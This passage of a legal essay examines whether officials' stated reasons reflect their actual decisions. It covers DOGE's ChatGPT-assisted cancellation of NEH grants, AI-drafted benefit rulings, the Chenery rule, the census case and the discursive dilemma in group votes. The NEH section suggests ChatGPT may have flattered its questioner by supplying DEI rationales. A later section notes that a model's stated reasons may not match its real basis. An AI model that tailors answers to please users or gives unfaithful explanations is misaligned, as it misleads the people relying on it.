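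The judge suspected that ChatGPT might have picked up from the repeated questions that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and the words "relate at all" could produce loose answers on their own. ChatGPT sometimes answered no, as it did for a grant for veterans in West Texas to discuss war literature. It answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, explaining that the series would recognize their contributions. McMahon treated the pair as close to a controlled comparison in which the decisive difference was ethnicity. The descriptions differed in other ways too, so it isn't a clean counterfactual test, but the wording of the second explanation supports her reading.

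If ChatGPT had answered no for one of the 1,057 grants marked as DEI, DOGE would probably have cancelled the grant anyway. According to the opinion, DOGE cancelled these grants only because of the mark, but the other figures make it doubtful that this was the only reason. About 1,477 grants were on the lists to cancel, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived. So DOGE cancelled roughly 420 grants that had no DEI mark (the counts come from different lists), apparently because the previous administration had awarded them.

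Fox and Cavanaugh may still have acted because of the DEI mark, as the loan officer who read no further acted because of the district flag. Jordan Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, attributes all of the more than 1,400 terminations to ChatGPT's outputs, which is more than the evidence supports.

### What the grantees and the court were told

The grantees never saw the spreadsheets. According to one version of the notice they received, their grants no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and failed to comply with their own terms, and NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. The notice also cited an executive order on eliminating activities that no statute required, but it did not mention DEI.

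The claim about non-compliance is the worst of these. DOGE had not checked whether any grantee had broken the terms, so non-compliance can't have been why it cancelled a grant. A scholar who believed the notice might have spent weeks gathering receipts and progress reports to prove she had complied. The invented lender's letter B would have the same effect on an applicant who had never paid a bill late.

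When the grantees sued, the government gave the court 27 documents, all from NEH, as the official record of the decision. None showed how the grants had been chosen, who had applied the criteria, or that keyword searches or ChatGPT had been used. American courts judge an agency by the grounds it relied on at the time, so a record like this leaves them very little to judge. In December 2025 the court ordered the government to produce the rest. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the missing items included a shared spreadsheet that had been the central tool of the review. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents.

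McMahon wrote that without these materials she could not have determined whether the stated justifications reflected the actual decision-making. Judging whether stated reasons are faithful can therefore depend heavily on who assembles the file. The first 27 documents would have supported the account that NEH reviewed its own grants and its chair ended them.

### What the court held

The court ruled against the government on three grounds.

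- **Lack of authority.** Congress gave power over NEH grants to the chair and gave none to DOGE. Executive orders could not fill the gap, and by their own terms they gave DOGE only an advisory role. Because DOGE had made the decisions, the terminations had no legal effect.
- **The First Amendment.** NEH grants pay for private people's speech, and the government may not take such funding away because it dislikes the views expressed. The court found that DOGE had done this to grants it associated with DEI. It had also penalized grants for their association with the Biden administration.
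- **Equal protection.** DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to pick out grants. Fox testified, for example, that a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans during Reconstruction, was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

The first ruling depends entirely on the difference between who made the decisions and who signed them. If McDonald had made the same choices himself, DOGE's lack of authority would not have been a problem, though the constitutional problems would have remained.

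The court did not rule that using ChatGPT was unlawful in itself. It also did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which American courts usually review an agency's reasons. Its jurisdiction over those claims was disputed, and it could grant relief without them. So the case does not establish that an agency's reasons are inadequate when a chatbot writes them.

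The government suggested that any discrimination by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. The judge replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected it, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called those answers an "intermediary step", but the government couldn't identify a single grant that he had decided not to cancel after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it. In *Cojocaru*, departures of that kind had shown that the trial judge decided the case himself.

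When lawyers questioned him, Fox defended several of the rationales. This shows that he agreed with them by then, but not that he had considered them before cancelling the grants. The ruling about ChatGPT settles who is legally responsible, but not what influenced the list. A chatbot's answer can affect which grants someone cancels even though the law treats the answer as his own.

The government appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) describes a separate appeal by the plaintiffs over closed NEH offices and programmes.

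### When a rubber stamp might be acceptable

Nevada planned to use a chatbot-like system for a more ordinary decision, the appeal of a ruling on unemployment benefits. When someone appeals, a human referee holds a hearing and writes a decision. As Pasquale describes the plan, Google's software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and supply an analysis. A referee would review each draft and sign it if she agreed. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

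Pasquale argues that a person should do the reasoning in most administrative cases. He makes exceptions for simple decisions that matter little, such as issuing a sport fishing licence, as long as people can appeal to a human. He wants the referee to check the draft for invented facts, but he doesn't think that is enough. He notes that the staff of two US federal judges used AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and referred to people who weren't in the case. Mistakes of fact are a particular danger in Nevada because a court reviewing the ruling can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

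One reply is that the software is only doing what a law clerk does. Pasquale has two answers. The weaker one is that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has experienced, whereas the software only predicts the next word, and that a ruling should come from someone who can understand what losing would mean to the claimant. It is weaker because how a system produces its text doesn't settle whether its analysis of a claim is sound, and many human rulings show little sign of compassion.

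His other answer draws on *Tickner*, and it would hold even if the software were excellent. If the law requires a particular person to consider the claim, she hasn't done so by approving someone else's consideration of it, whether a clerk's or a machine's. British and Australian courts can also set aside a decision if an official relied so heavily on a tool that she failed to use her own discretion. American law has no such doctrine, so a claimant in Nevada would have more trouble bringing this complaint than one in Sydney.

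The law professor Adam Samaha is more tolerant. In "Rubber Stamps", which Pasquale quotes, he argues that people can have respectable reasons for approving things without much thought. It can help them make good enough decisions without too much time or effort, or cope with too much work and with rules that require a signature from someone too busy to study every file.

NEH's normal procedure supports him. Expert panels assess each application, staff make recommendations, the council reviews them, and then the chair decides. According to testimony in the case, chairs accept the council's recommendation more than 90 percent of the time because they trust the earlier stages. A chair who goes through those files quickly does little harm, because people who know the subject have read the applications and he can still say no. But when Fox copied ChatGPT's rationales into his spreadsheet, nobody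 before him had read the applications for that purpose, and he apparently rejected none of the results.

So a quick signature is easier to defend when the work behind it is good, and much harder to defend when the signature is supposed to be the check on that work. Nevada's referee is there to catch the software's mistakes. If she agrees with a draft, she only has to sign it, but if she disagrees, she has to revise it and the department investigates the discrepancy. With five minutes per case, she will feel some pressure to agree. The claimant receives a reasoned ruling with a human signature either way, and can't tell from the text whether the referee thought about the case.

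Samaha considers "thoughtfulness audits", which would check whether officials are thinking, but he has doubts about them. Rubber-stamping is hard to define and to verify. Audits cost money, and the people who want them, such as judges, often couldn't run them. These objections are weaker for Nevada than for a cabinet minister who decides a few unusual cases a year. The department handles many similar claims, and it would already have a record of every time a referee disagreed with the software. If a referee never disagrees in a thousand cases, either the software is very good or she isn't reading the drafts. The department could find out which by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to her queue and correcting them before they reached a claimant.

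## Why courts reject reasons supplied after the decision

American judges seldom let anyone question officials about how they made a decision, so courts look instead at what the agency wrote when it acted. In the leading opinion on those written reasons, Justice Frankfurter held in 1943 that a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency itself relied on. If those grounds fail, the court may not uphold the decision on better grounds that someone thinks of later.

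Courts are more lenient with other institutions than with agencies. When a lower court reaches the right result for a wrong reason, a higher court normally affirms the result, because sending the case back would waste time. Kevin Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (2007) that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. The stricter rule for agencies therefore needs a separate justification.

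### The managers who bought shares

The rule takes its name from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation et al* (1943). A company that owned water, gas and electricity businesses was reorganizing, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to approve the plan. While the SEC considered successive drafts, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. They paid about $328,000 for shares that the final draft would have converted into new stock with a book value of about $1.16 million.

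The SEC found no fraud and accepted that the managers had bought openly at a fair price. It still made them surrender the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. Its stated reason was that managers owe shareholders a duty of fair dealing, and that this duty ruled out such purchases under principles courts had already established.

Frankfurter found no such principle in the court decisions the SEC had cited. By then the SEC's lawyers had another defence. They argued that managers control the timing and terms of a reorganization, and that the SEC knew from long experience why a strict rule was needed. Frankfurter accepted that the SEC could have acted on that ground. But it hadn't, and he judged the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done". He reasoned that an appeal court can't make a policy judgment that Congress left to the SEC, just as it can't decide a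 necessary fact that a jury left undecided.

Justice Hugo Black and two colleagues dissented. Black thought that the SEC had obviously drawn on its experience as well as on the court decisions and that the majority was merely making it "use more words".

The managers asked for the same treatment as other shareholders, and in 1945 the SEC refused again, this time with a longer explanation. It said that managers set accounting and dividend policy, draft the reorganization plan and can amend it whenever they like, so if they are also buying shares, they have a motive and the means to keep the price low. The SEC said it did not need to show bad intent, because it would be practically impossible to prove that such purchases had done no harm.

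In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld this order in *Chenery II*. The Court acknowledged that the SEC had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". Justice Robert Jackson, joined by Frankfurter, objected that the order, the evidence and the legislation were unchanged. He thought the ruling made judicial review "a hopeless formality". He also found it absurd to defer to the SEC's experience of a problem that, as the majority said, the agency had never faced.

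In 1947 the Court accepted reasons close to the ones it had rejected in 1943, because the commissioners themselves had now adopted them, where before only the SEC's lawyers had offered them. Perhaps Black was right that the danger of managers' trading had been the SEC's actual reason all along. Or perhaps the commissioners wanted to keep the result and adopted the best defence available. We can't tell which from the opinions, and the rule didn't require the Court to find out, because the Court held that the SEC had made a new decision in 1945 and given its reasons at the time.

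### Lawyers' arguments and foregone conclusions

The rule's most quoted sentence comes from the Supreme Court's *Burlington Truck Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1962). Twelve small trucking companies in Nebraska had resisted a union, and the union pressured many larger companies to stop exchanging freight with them. The small companies set up a new carrier and asked the Interstate Commerce Commission to license it. The commission granted the licence. It could instead have ordered the larger companies to accept the freight, but it wrote only that the existence of other remedies "does not alter the situation".

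In court, the commission's lawyers argued that an order to the larger trucking companies would not have worked. Justice Byron White replied that the commission had never found this, and that courts "may not accept appellate counsel's *post hoc* rationalizations for agency action". He added that the evidence suggested such an order could have worked, since some of the larger companies had kept handling the freight without serious trouble.

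*Burlington* explicitly banned lawyers' after-the-fact arguments, and the Court repeated the ban three years later in *Labor Board v. Metropolitan Ins. Co.* *Burlington* is often described as extending the rule to lawyers' arguments, but the argument that failed in 1943 had also come from lawyers.

Courts face a harder question when the agency would almost certainly decide the same way again. In the Supreme Court's *Harry C. Calcutt, III v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023), a regulator had barred the former head of a Michigan bank from the industry and fined him $125,000 over his handling of a group of loans. The regulator's board thought it didn't need to show that he was the proximate cause of the bank's losses, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to carry legal responsibility. An appeal court disagreed and also narrowed the list of harms. It found him responsible for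 a $30,000 loss and only part of another $6.4 million, and it excluded the bank's legal and investigative costs. It still upheld the penalties because it thought returning the case to the regulator would be an idle formality.

The Supreme Court reversed in a short unsigned opinion. A court may overlook a wrong reason where the law required the agency to reach that result, but this board could choose whether to punish him and how severely. Anyone who has the invented lender's formula can correct one input and work out whether the lender would still refuse, but there is no such way to work out whether the board would think a ban too harsh once most of the harm was removed from the case.

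The law professor Nicholas Bagley criticized the ruling the next day in *Chenery in the Trenches*, published in Notice & Comment. He wrote that every federal appeals court upholds flawed decisions when it is confident that the agency would reach the same result again, most often in disability and immigration cases. The Administrative Procedure Act also requires courts to consider whether an error did any harm. Bagley conceded that Calcutt's case may have been a poor one for this approach, but he objected that the Court had cast doubt on a sensible practice without asking why judges had adopted it.

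### Can the agency itself add reasons later?

In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a policy that deferred the deportation of certain people who had come to the country as children and made them eligible to work and receive some benefits. The only reason Duke gave was that the policy was illegal. A court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department a chance to issue a fuller one. In June 2018 her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memorandum that let Duke's decision stand and gave three reasons: DACA was illegal; even if it wasn't, its legality was doubtful enough to justify ending it; and there were policy grounds for ending it, such as a preference for leaving the matter to Congress.

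In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to consider the two new reasons. It said that an agency whose explanation falls short can either explain its original reasoning more fully or make a new decision, with new reasons and whatever procedures a new decision requires. Nielsen had expressly left Duke's decision in place, so she could only elaborate on Duke's reasons, and Duke had never mentioned legal doubt or policy.

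Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in partial dissent, thought the rule restricts only what lawyers may argue in court, not what agencies may do. Chief Justice John Roberts answered for the majority that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". New reasons from an official, like new reasons from a lawyer, make challengers respond to a justification that keeps changing, and may have been adopted only to help win the lawsuit. Nielsen's reasons came nine months after the decision, when three courts had already found fault with Duke's explanation. *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* (Eidelson 2020) defends the Court's refusal to consider them. Eidelson had co-written a brief for some of the challengers.

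Kavanaugh's objection has some force because Nielsen, unlike a hired advocate, ran the department and could have ended DACA herself for all three reasons. But Duke made the decision in September 2017, and Nielsen's views about policy don't show why Duke acted. They might explain why Nielsen left the decision in place, and a court would have had to consider them if she had presented that as a new decision of her own.

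The ruling also shows that courts allow a late explanation if it spells out the reasoning the agency followed at the time. Judges check this by comparing the new text with the old one rather than asking the official what she had been thinking. An official who acted on two reasons but wrote down only one will therefore find it hard to get a court to consider the other.

The Court excluded Nielsen's additions and set Duke's decision aside. The legal advice that bound Duke concerned work permits and other benefits, but she had not considered whether to end those benefits and keep deferring deportations. She had also not considered what would happen to people who had built their lives around the policy.

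### Is the rule justified?

The case for the rule rests on three premises:

1. Congress gave the choice to the agency, so a court that supplies a missing reason is making the choice itself.
2. Having to give reasons improves a decision only if the agency must work them out before it is committed.
3. The lawyers who defend a decision did not make it, and their job is to win.

The premise about who holds the choice is the most secure. It explains both *Chenery* decisions, since the courts could not make the SEC's choice for it but the SEC was free to choose again. It also explains the exception in *Calcutt*, because an agency that has to reach a certain result has no choice for a court to take over. The Federalist Society's *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery* (1999) reports Judge Laurence Silberman's example of how a judge's own idea can become the agency's position. The judge can ask the agency's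 lawyer, in a friendly way, whether she means to argue it, and she says yes because she wants to win.

Stack gives this premise a constitutional basis. He argues that Congress may delegate power to an agency only if the agency must state its grounds for using it. The *Chenery* rule then ensures that politically accountable officials, not just their lawyers, have embraced those grounds. (He also uses the theory to explain why courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024.) The law review article *Chenery Unmasked* rejects the constitutional claim. It argues that judges made the rule to encourage responsible agencies and efficient courts, so judges can change it.

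Stack's argument explains why someone accountable ought to adopt the reasons, but a court that reads only the official text can't tell whether anyone did. For example, the NEH termination notices carried the chair's typed name, though he had opposed some of the cancellations. The premise about choice also doesn't explain *Regents*, where the late reasons came from the official to whom Congress had given the choice.

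*Regents* depends much more on the premise about timing. Ronald Levin, a law professor on the same panel, argued that once an agency has adopted a policy, it becomes invested in it and will offer any rationale that keeps it in place. Silberman added that the rule gives agencies an incentive to examine a policy closely before anyone sues. Both points are plausible, but *Chenery II* fits them poorly. By 1945 the SEC had been defending the same result for more than three years. If an agency's investment in a policy makes its reasons suspect, sending the case back gives the agency a chance to supply more suspect reasons.

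How often this happens is an empirical question. The panel thought that agencies might simply adopt their lawyers' rationale after losing, or might become timid and reverse themselves too often, and it called for more data. Bagley concedes that strict enforcement may improve decisions over time, but it also makes every decision more expensive, and he thinks the size of each effect is hard to know. Psychologists have at least tested whether people reason better when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves.

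The lawyers who defend an agency's decision in court didn't make it, but neither did the staff and lawyers who often draft the agency's original reasons. The test should be whether the decider adopted the reasons as her own. Christopher Wright, then the top lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, made a more practical objection. Companies that challenge a rule often hire new lawyers for the appeal, who make clearer arguments than the agency heard before. When the agency's lawyers answer these new arguments, they look as if they are inventing reasons.

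Levin suggested two ways to loosen the rule. Courts could accept a wider range of reasons if these had received proper deliberation, even if the agency's heads had not consciously decided each issue. They could also let lawyers show that a reason had been part of the agency's thinking all along. The second idea would bring courts closer to asking what the operative reason was. It would also require evidence about how officials reached their decision, which American courts are reluctant to hear.

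*Chenery Unmasked* goes further, arguing that a flat ban on late reasons was a mistake because relying on them is sometimes sensible, and that courts have responded by "cheating" on the rule while professing to follow it. It proposes replacing the ban with a case-by-case test of reasonableness. The critics are persuasive about disability claims with a trivial error, where a second round delays the claimant by months without changing the outcome. They are less persuasive about a decision like Duke's, where the missing reasons concerned options she had apparently never considered.

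### How English courts treat late reasons

English judges are also suspicious of late reasons, but they allow themselves more discretion to accept them. The leading case is *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996). Mr Ermakov had moved from Greece to London with his family and applied to the council for housing, saying they had left because of harassment. The council refused, writing that it was not satisfied the harassment had happened. After he sued, the official responsible swore that he had in fact accepted Mr Ermakov's account, but thought the family could reasonably have stayed in Greece.

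The Court of Appeal refused to uphold the decision on the basis of the new reason. It held that a court may admit later evidence to clarify the stated reasons and, exceptionally, to correct or add to them, for example where someone left out a word or expressed a point badly. A court should be very cautious about doing so, and should generally reject evidence that contradicts the original reasons. In *R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), a judge listed things to check, including whether there is a real risk that someone composed the new reasons afterwards to support the decision.

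That is a question about faithfulness. An English judge can weigh it directly, while an American judge would usually exclude the new reason and send the case back. In practice the results are often similar. Duke's department would probably have done no better in an English court, because Nielsen's policy reasons added substance rather than correcting the wording.

*Ermakov* also shows that a strict rule about timing can lead a court to reject a true account of a decision. The official's sworn statement may have been accurate, and his letter wrong about his own decision. There is still a good argument for rejecting the statement, since the letter was about whether the harassment happened and Ermakov prepared to dispute that. Had he known that the council believed him, he could have argued about whether his family could have stayed.

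### The census: a reason that was on time and false

The Secretary of Commerce gave his voting rights reason in the same memorandum that announced the citizenship question, so courts could not reject it as too late. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the U.S. Supreme Court also found his reasoning good enough, taken at face value. The Census Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people without the question, compared with 13.8 million with it. The bureau predicted that the question would cut responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%, but it couldn't rule out other explanations for the pattern behind that figure. The Court held that a Secretary could reasonably risk the lower response rate.

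He lost anyway, because the Court did not believe this was why he had acted. Much of the evidence came from more than 12,000 pages of internal documents that the government had left out of the original record. They showed that after Commerce found an agency to request the question, the Justice Department, Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to that department's letter of request. The letter asked specifically for a census question, not just for better data. When the Census Bureau then offered to discuss other ways of meeting the need, the Justice Department declined.

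That refusal is especially informative because it comes close to a counterfactual test. If the department had mainly wanted good data, it should have been interested in an offer of another way to get them, but the offer was useless if it mainly wanted to help Commerce get its question.

Roberts and the four liberal justices therefore sent the decision back. Roberts wrote that judicial review had to be more than "an empty ritual", and that the explanation was "more of a distraction". The Court didn't hold that a citizenship question was unlawful. As SCOTUSblog reported, the administration could try again, but it had told the justices it had to finalize the form within days. The census went ahead without the question.

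Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for three dissenters, said that the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He thought a court could find pretext only if the stated reason "did not factor at all" in the decision. He read the early approaches to other offices as a sign that citizenship data had other uses, such as in immigration policy. That would give the Secretary additional reasons, which the law allows him to leave unstated. Thomas also pointed out that the acting head of the Civil Rights Division had drafted the request and five other Justice Department lawyers had reviewed it. He feared that opponents of every major policy would now allege bad motives and demand documents. Justice Samuel Alito, quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, said that judges had no authority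 to ask whether the Secretary's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons".

Thomas's reading of the approaches to other offices is fair, but a misleading explanation could pass his test with very little truth in it. According to the majority, the Voting Rights Act had played "an insignificant role", which is slightly more than none. A Secretary who gave the Act one per cent of the weight and presented it as his whole reason would pass, though anyone who relied on his memorandum would badly misunderstand the decision. A US lender has less freedom, since it must disclose every principal reason for refusing a loan.

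The courts never established the Secretary's actual reasons. The trial judge found only that they were unknown and had nothing to do with the Voting Rights Act. So we can show that a stated reason is unfaithful without finding the true one, just as the invented lender's formula is enough to refute letter B.

Timing and truth are therefore separate requirements. The Secretary gave a false reason at the time of his decision, while the official in Ermakov may have given a true one too late. A rule about timing gives some protection against falsehood, because a reason written before anyone sues is less likely to have been invented for the lawsuit. But officials can expect lawsuits, so the rule also gives an official with a motive he can't defend an incentive to prepare a respectable reason in advance. The policy director at Commerce was looking for one months before the announcement.

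### When a chatbot drafts the agency's reasons

Agencies can now get a respectable reason from a chatbot in seconds, and lawyers have begun to argue about whether such a reason should count as the agency's own. The NEH ruling did not settle the question.

Arvind Salem, in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026), compares AI explanations to pretext, because nothing guarantees that the reason a model gives for a recommendation is the one it used. Courts face a similar difficulty with people, and Salem says they cope by policing an agency's procedures as a proxy for its reasoning. He doubts this will work for AI. Courts tolerate hidden human motives because somebody has to decide, whereas agencies can choose not to use AI. Human staff also swear oaths, and whistleblower protections and transparency laws encourage them to be candid. Salem also worries that an agency that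 follows a model's recommendation adopts any forbidden factor behind it, such as race.

Salem may be too pessimistic about what an agency can find out. Officials can run counterfactual tests on a model but not on a minister. The protections he lists also still apply when a chatbot is involved. The official who used it still took an oath, and transparency laws can still cover her records.

Orbea and Froude, of the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argue in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI* that judges should review some uses of AI more closely than others. They are fairly relaxed about experts who use AI to summarize documents or find facts with their sources. They want much closer review if an agency gives a model all the public comments and past rules and asks it to write a new rule, because the agency would then be handing over its duty to reason. They also want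 closer review where Congress left the agency many value judgments to make, or where rights or safety are at stake. One of their examples is a policy on where to house pregnant teenagers who have arrived in the country alone.

They argue that current AI can't weigh evidence and give reasons, partly because it works by predicting words. This is the weaker part of their case because it will date quickly and depends on a disputed view of reasoning. Their point about value choices would still apply to a much better model. Someone has to decide how far to favour a quick release over careful vetting of relatives, and if the draft already reflects a choice, perhaps no official ever made it.

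Both pieces fail to separate two situations that raise different questions. If a model's recommendation determined the outcome, the agency has to find out what led to the recommendation. If an official decided for herself and then asked a chatbot to write the reasons, the question is whether the text states her reasons, and the model's inner workings hardly matter. Like the policy director at Commerce, the chatbot has access to those reasons only if the decider supplies them.

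If an official signs a text that she knows misstates her reasons, she is giving an ordinary pretext, whoever drafted it. Perhaps more often, she will skim a fluent draft, find nothing to object to and sign it. In that case nobody has lied, and the *Chenery* rule does not bar the reasons, because the agency issued them on time and in its own name. A court will treat them as the grounds on which she acted unless someone looks beyond the text for her actual reasons.

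The best evidence may be what she typed. A request to "write the strongest justification for ending this programme" would suggest that the decision came before the reasons, much as the emails at Commerce did. If she instead set out her own reasons and asked for clearer prose, that would suggest the reasons came first. Either request would help a court only if the agency kept the exchange and included it in the record.

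Chatbots also weaken the evidence that courts have long drawn from omissions in written reasons. The Interstate Commerce Commission lost in *Burlington* because it had written nothing about why the obvious alternative wouldn't work, and Duke lost because she had written nothing about continuing to hold off deportations while ending the benefits. In both cases, the omission was good evidence that the decision-maker hadn't thought the alternative through. A chatbot can add a sensible paragraph on every alternative before anyone signs, whether or not the official has considered any of them.

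## Group votes that no shared reason explains

An official who signs a chatbot's draft could have written down her own reasons first, but a committee that decides by vote may have no shared reason for its decision, even if every member is honest.

Suppose a panel of three has to decide whether to revoke a bar's licence after a complaint that it served drinks past closing time one night. The panel must revoke the licence if the bar served late and this was a serious breach. Otherwise the bar keeps it. Member A thinks the bar served late and that this was serious. B thinks it served late, but that one late night is minor. C thinks one late night would be serious, but doesn't believe the witnesses.

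| Member | Was there a breach? | Is such a breach serious? | Revoke? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (2–1) |

The bar keeps its licence, and an officer has to write the panel's reasons. If he writes that the panel found no breach, he contradicts two of its three members, and if he writes that it found the breach minor, he also contradicts two. He could truthfully write that the panel was not satisfied that there had been a serious breach, but that only restates the outcome, and the owner still won't know whether he would lose the licence for a second late night.

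The loan committee described earlier had no majority for either reason for refusing. This panel's position is worse, because a majority rejected each reason that could explain its vote. If B had thought the breach serious, or C had believed the witnesses, the bar would have lost its licence. A counterfactual test would therefore identify both reasons as causes of the result, even though the panel as a whole held neither. The officer can be accurate only by reporting each member's reasons separately.

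### From courts to a theorem

The American law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this problem in courts. In "Unpacking the Court" (1986), they complained that theories of how appeal judges decide cases left out the fact that the judges decide as a group. In their standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One of three judges accepts both points, and the other two each reject a different one. The defendant wins by two to one if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on each point and apply the law to the results. Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox*.

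In *The One and the Many* (1993), Kornhauser and Sager proposed that judges hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing factors such as how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome matters more than the rationale. But each judge may choose the method that gives the result she wants. The two judges who think the defendant isn't liable would then choose a vote on liability, and the metavote would have the same result as that vote.

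The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed that the problem isn't peculiar to courts or to majority voting. They call the general version the *discursive dilemma*. In their theorem, the group has at least two members and has to judge a set of connected claims like the panel's. Each member's judgments are complete (she accepts every claim or its opposite), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts any claim in the set that follows from others she accepts). The group's judgments must have the same three properties. The rule that combines the members' judgments must also meet three conditions:

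- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of views that such members could hold.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a claim depends only on which members accept that claim, and it depends on them in the same way for every claim.

List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no rule can meet all these conditions. The licence panel shows why. Three claims have two supporters each: that there was a breach (A and B), that such a breach is serious (A and C), and that there was no serious breach (B and C). Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group has to accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept that there was a serious breach, even though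 it has rejected the claim that there was a breach.

For larger groups with an odd number of members, List and Pettit add pairs of people with opposite views, whose votes cancel out on each of the three claims. Even-numbered groups are simpler, because half the members can assert that there was a serious breach while the other half deny it.

The theorem therefore covers two-thirds rules, unanimity rules and even a perverse rule under which the minority wins. But it doesn't rule out rational groups, because it assumes systematicity, which List and Pettit admit is a demanding condition. A panel might sensibly treat "was there a breach?" differently from "should we revoke?"

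The dilemma also doesn't arise in many votes. List showed that majority voting gives a coherent result if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. A, B and C can't be lined up this way, but when a group can, the person in the middle is always in the majority, and an officer could truthfully write up that person's views as the group's.

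### What each way out gives up

The panel could vote on the premises and apply its rule to the results. It would then revoke the licence, and the officer's job would be easy, because the findings he reports would have settled the outcome. But two of the three members oppose that outcome.

Voting on the premises can even impose a decision that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable, and each rejects a different one of these premises. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but each premise has a majority, so a vote on the premises would approve it. Members who foresee a result they oppose also have a motive to vote dishonestly. B could save the bar by denying a breach that she believes happened, and the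 letter would then report a finding that only C sincerely made. The members may also disagree about which questions are the premises.

Another option is to vote on the outcome and publish separate reasons, as appeal courts often do. The bar keeps its licence, as most of the panel wants, and every published reason can be faithful. But the panel then has no collective view about the breach or its seriousness, so the owner gets little guidance and the next panel has no finding to follow. This is still the best option if the aim is to describe how the decision was made.

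Giving one member authority over the group's judgments produces a single coherent account, but it gives up anonymity. In List and Pettit's simplest version, that member's views become the group's on everything, including the outcome, so A, given that authority, would revoke the licence alone. In a milder arrangement, the members decide the outcome by vote and the chair writes the reasons. If B is the chair, B will write that there was a breach but it was minor. The letter will be well argued, plausible and faithful to B's views, but two of the three members believed that such a breach was serious.

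A panel could also require nearly everyone to agree before it makes a finding. With three claims to vote on, List's result guarantees consistency if every finding needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which on this panel means all three votes. A, B and C would then make no findings. List and Pettit doubt that many groups could get their work done this way.

### Writing reasons for councillors who overruled the experts

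In England, a council's professional planning officers write a report recommending whether to allow a development, and elected councillors on the planning committee read it and vote. If the councillors follow the recommendation, courts usually infer that they did so for the officers' reasons. If they reject it, the report supports a different result, and officers may have to write the reasons for a decision they advised against. Staff who draft for a single official can ask her why she decided as she did, but planning officers would have to ask everyone who voted with the majority.

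Brighton's council tried this in a case where the committee had followed its officers' advice. Councillors had voted seven to four to let a developer replace a house with eight flats. The notice granting permission gave no reasons, though the law then required them, and a neighbour sued. Five months after the vote, a council lawyer wrote to the seven councillors who had voted in favour and asked for their reasons.

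In their answers, one councillor mentioned the reputable architect and another the need for housing in the South-East. Councillor Watkins wrote that the new building would not exceed the footprint of the old one, which was wrong. When the lawyer pointed this out, Watkins replied that he might have misremembered, and the only reason he now gave was that he had seen no cause to go against the officers. Officers then wrote, in one statement for everybody, that the councillors had thought the increase in height and footprint acceptable on such a large, well-screened site. Yet Watkins had first denied any increase in footprint, and another councillor had called the two footprints much the same.

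In *Wall, R (on the application of) v Brighton & Hove City Council* (2004), Mr Justice Sullivan quashed the permission. He thought the lawyer's letters were scrupulously fair, but that the committee should have agreed its reasons in public and the officers should have taken the matter back to it while memories were fresh. An earlier court had been more lenient in a case about a quarry, where each councillor had given different reasons. It read all the councillors as accepting the officers' report but stressing different parts of it, and the judge said this reading took only "a limited degree of beneficence". That may have been right about the quarry, but a court that reads replies so generously will find a shared reason in almost any set of them.

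In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), Lord Carnwath gave the leading judgment on councillors who reject advice. A developer wanted to build 521 homes in a protected valley near Dover, as part of a larger scheme that included £5 million for the area's heritage. In a report of about 135 pages, the council's officers recommended only 365 homes, to spare the most exposed land, and conditions to make sure that a promised hotel was built. The developer's consultants said the smaller scheme could not go ahead because it would make the land worth less than nothing, but the council's advisers disagreed.

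In June 2013 the committee voted to accept the recommendation, but with 521 homes. The minutes don't give the vote count. The meeting then stopped for 25 minutes while the officers reworded their recommendation to fit, and the committee approved the new version. When the council issued the permission in 2015, it attached 183 conditions but no statement of its main reasons, although environmental regulations required one.

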